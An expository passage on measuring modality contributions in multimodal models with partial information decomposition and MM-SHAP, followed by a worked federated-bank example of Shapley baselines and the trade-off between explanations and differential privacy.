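Synergy, the information available only when sources are combined, makes up an estimated 75% of the total for VQA 2.0 and 83% for CLEVR. This is expected, since the answers depend on both a question and a picture. Sarcasm can also require combining sources, because it often lies in a contradiction between words and tone. When people rated the same kinds of interaction in six datasets, their ratings agreed with the estimates about the largest component in four.

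Liang and colleagues trained ten types of model on artificial datasets that each emphasised redundancy, unique information or synergy. The models captured synergy least well, averaging 0.21 bits, compared with 0.41 for redundancy and 0.37 for unique information. Models that mostly add up separate contributions did worst on synergy, at about 0.1 bits. PID also helped predict what happens when a source is missing. A model's accuracy fell more if the missing source supplied much unique information, but it could also fall when unique information was low and synergy was high.

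Estimates for large inputs can be inaccurate. On an artificial dataset built to contain 0.56 bits of pure synergy, the BATCH estimation method gave 0.15 bits of synergy and 0.11 bits of redundancy that wasn't there. When the 0.56 bits were unique to one source, it gave 0.30 bits of unique information. BATCH correctly identified the largest component in both cases but underestimated its size.

### Measuring contributions without accuracy

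Accuracy is a poor measure of which inputs a model uses. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, give the example of a model that has to say whether a caption matches a picture. Shown a dog with a caption about a cat, it correctly answers no. If researchers delete the picture, the caption still doesn't match, so the answer stays correct and the picture appears to contribute nothing. Accuracy also misses a model's use of the picture when the model misreads it.

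MM-SHAP therefore applies Shapley values to the model's output, whether or not it is right. The players are the words of the text and patches of the image. Parcalabescu and Frank mask random selections of them, estimate a Shapley value φ for each, and add up the absolute values for each modality:

text share = Σ|φ| over words / (Σ|φ| over words + Σ|φ| over patches)

The measure uses absolute values because it is meant to show whether a modality is active, whichever way it pushes the output. Opposing effects of different words therefore don't cancel out. If two words contribute +2 and −2 and the image contributes +1, the text share is 4/5, even though the text's net contribution is zero.

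Earlier studies disagreed about whether models that combine text and images rely more on the text or the images. On a benchmark of captions with small errors, Parcalabescu and Frank found that the answer depends on the model. The average text share was 41.9% for LXMERT, 50.7% for CLIP and between 56.0% and 62.4% for four versions of ALBEF. The share did not correlate with accuracy.

Their results for LXMERT on questions about photographs show how much the choice of value function matters. The model answered 72.5% of questions correctly with both inputs, 31% without the image and 8% without the question. If we assume it would get none right without either input, the Shapley values based on accuracy are 47.75 points for text and 24.75 for the image. Text therefore accounts for 66% of the total, compared with 51.5% under MM-SHAP. The interaction between the inputs is at least 33.5 points, so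 most of the accuracy beyond what the question alone allows comes from using both. MM-SHAP doesn't measure this interaction, so it would report 50% both for a model with two interchangeable sources and for one that needs both.

*Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025) extends the definition to models that give text answers about a recording by also summing the contributions over every token of the answer.

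### Text, pictures and sound in recent models

*A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) reports that earlier work overwhelmingly found models relying more on some modalities than others, most often on language when the models also process images. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) fits this pattern. It calculates Shapley values for video, audio and text from the accuracy that ten models lose when a modality is corrupted, and text had the largest value for all ten. For the model Phi-4 on artificial test cases, the values were 0.36 for text, 0.24 for video and 0.06 for audio. This is to be expected, since the text typically contains the question.

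Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, applied partial information decomposition to 26 openly available models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. They analysed information about the model's own answer rather than the correct one. To simulate a missing image or question, they replaced its internal representation with noise of a similar scale. The information that only the image could supply was consistently small, probably because a picture rarely determines an answer without a question.

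Synergy between image and text correlated strongly with accuracy on general visual reasoning (0.75) and on questions that can lead models to report absent objects (0.74). The correlations were weaker on a second test of such errors (0.36) and on medical questions (0.43), where models seemed to depend more on knowledge from the language side. Synergy seems to reflect more than a model's confidence, because total information hardly correlated with accuracy (0.16) on the absent-object questions. Models with more synergy also lost more accuracy when the researchers removed the image. Xiu and colleagues acknowledge that these are associations and that their method doesn't cover free-form answers.

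They also retrained one model, LLaVA-1.5, and tracked its synergy through both stages of training. Synergy stayed low while the model learned to align images with words, and rose only once it trained on instructions about images. A developer whose model ignores images therefore has reason to check the second stage first.

In *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) account for the question's special role by holding it fixed and decomposing only what video and audio add. They tested three models on questions about music videos, including a set designed to require both video and audio.

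| Model | Unique to video | Unique to audio | Synergy | Accuracy | Accuracy without audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITA-1.5 7B | 1.35 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 57.8% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 1.42 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 62.0% | 58.0% |

Fang and colleagues call this a "sensory synergy bottleneck", meaning that the models accept both inputs but base their answers mostly on information from one of them, usually video. They used BATCH, which may understate synergy. In the artificial datasets, the share of synergy it recovered was only about half the share of unique information it recovered. The true ratio of video's unique information to synergy could therefore be half what the table suggests, but video's unique information would still be at least twice the synergy.

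Low synergy could also be partly a property of the test. Removing the sound lowered accuracy by only 1.6 to 4 percentage points on questions that supposedly require it, so many of them may be answerable from the picture alone. The models can use sound when they have to. VITA-1.5's accuracy on questions about the audio fell from 51.6% to 25.4% without sound.

The question a model is asked also affects how it combines its inputs. When Fang and colleagues kept the same recording but changed the question from "Is the violin playing the high pitch?" to "Which instrument is being played?", synergy in the later layers fell substantially. A statement such as "this model relies on video" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which questions the model was asked.

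A separate experiment used PID to improve training. Examples counted three times as much as normal if a model seemed able to combine image and text but did not, and half as much if it answered mainly from the text. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one reasoning benchmark from 62.0% to 64.3%. For Gemma3-12B, which already relied heavily on language, accuracy fell from 56.2% to 54.3%.

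### One model, two local explanations

Two banks that use the same federated model can give an applicant the same score but opposite explanations. Suppose the model is linear and gives two points for each year in the current job, and an applicant has three years. In a linear model, the Shapley value of a feature is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Each bank sees only its own customers, so each uses its own average. The applicant's time in the job therefore has a positive Shapley value at a bank where the average is below three years and a negative one where it is above.

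| | Average years in job | Contribution of the applicant's three years |
|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 1 | 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 |
| Bank 2 | 4 | 2 × (3 − 4) = −2 |

Bank 1 tells her that her time in the job raised her score, while Bank 2 tells her that it lowered her score. Both are right, because each bank compares her with a different group of people. An auditor who saw only the explanations might wrongly conclude that the banks use different models.

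The banks could agree on a common baseline. If they have the same number of customers, the joint average is 2.5 years and the contribution is 1 at both. If Bank 1 has three times as many, the average is 1.75 and the contribution is 2.5. A common baseline suits an auditor who compares banks, while a local one shows the applicant how she compares with the people she is competing with. Either is acceptable if the explanation is clear about the comparison group. A counterfactual avoids this choice because it compares the applicant with an altered version of herself. For example, another year in the job would add two points at either bank.

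To compute a joint average, however, the banks must share some information about their customers. With only two banks, each could work out the other's average from the joint one.

### The conflict with privacy

In 2019, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues warned that explanations could undermine the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect. They say that federated learning "guarantees data privacy" because records never leave the device, but also that a participant might use explanation methods to learn about the data behind the part of a model it receives. The second statement is safer because a model or its explanations can still reflect records that stay on the device.

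Explanations can reveal confidential training data or details of the model itself. The risk to training data is most obvious in explanations by example, which may show an applicant the details of earlier customers. Explanations can also disclose the model because they are supposed to convey how it works. Combining data sources adds to the risk because the sources overlap. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe a system that combines mobile phone and transport data, where information withheld from one source may become apparent from another. An accurate account of how the system relates its sources could make the withheld information easier to infer.

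Differential privacy, a common defence, adds random noise to a result so that changing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but requires more noise.

In the federated example, this can make the explanation less accurate. Suppose time in a job ranges from 0 to 10 years and Bank 1 publishes its average with noise. Among n customers, one person can change the average by at most 10/n. The standard method adds noise with a typical size of 10/(nε), and the weight of 2 doubles that error in the explanation.

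| Customers | Typical error in the average (ε = 1) | Typical error in a contribution of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The noise is negligible with 1,000 customers, but with five the error is typically as large as the contribution, and the explanation would have the wrong sign in about 18% of cases. For the same level of protection, explanations would be least reliable for small banks, rare diseases and minority groups. Publishing a new noisy average for every applicant would eventually remove the protection, because someone could average out the noise. The bank should therefore publish one noisy average and reuse it.

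Developers can instead add noise while they train the model. An explanation may then describe the trained model faithfully, but the model itself may predict less accurately. A comparison of defences should report losses in the faithfulness of explanations separately from losses in predictive accuracy.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues wrote that data fusion, privacy and explainability "have not been analysed together so far". This is now at least partly out of date. Researchers working on multimodal models now explain fusion in detail. Baker and Xiang (2023), in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, cite four works to show that developers can combine explanation with privacy-preserving techniques, and conclude that doing so need not compromise the other requirements of responsible AI, including transparency. That may hold for large datasets, but the bank with five customers cannot have both strong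 protection and a reliable explanation of this kind.

Work on two of the three topics does not settle how all three interact. To find out, researchers would have to take one model trained on several parties' data and measure both how faithful its explanations are and how much they disclose. The studies of MM-SHAP and PID address how a model uses its sources, not what an explanation reveals about the people in them.
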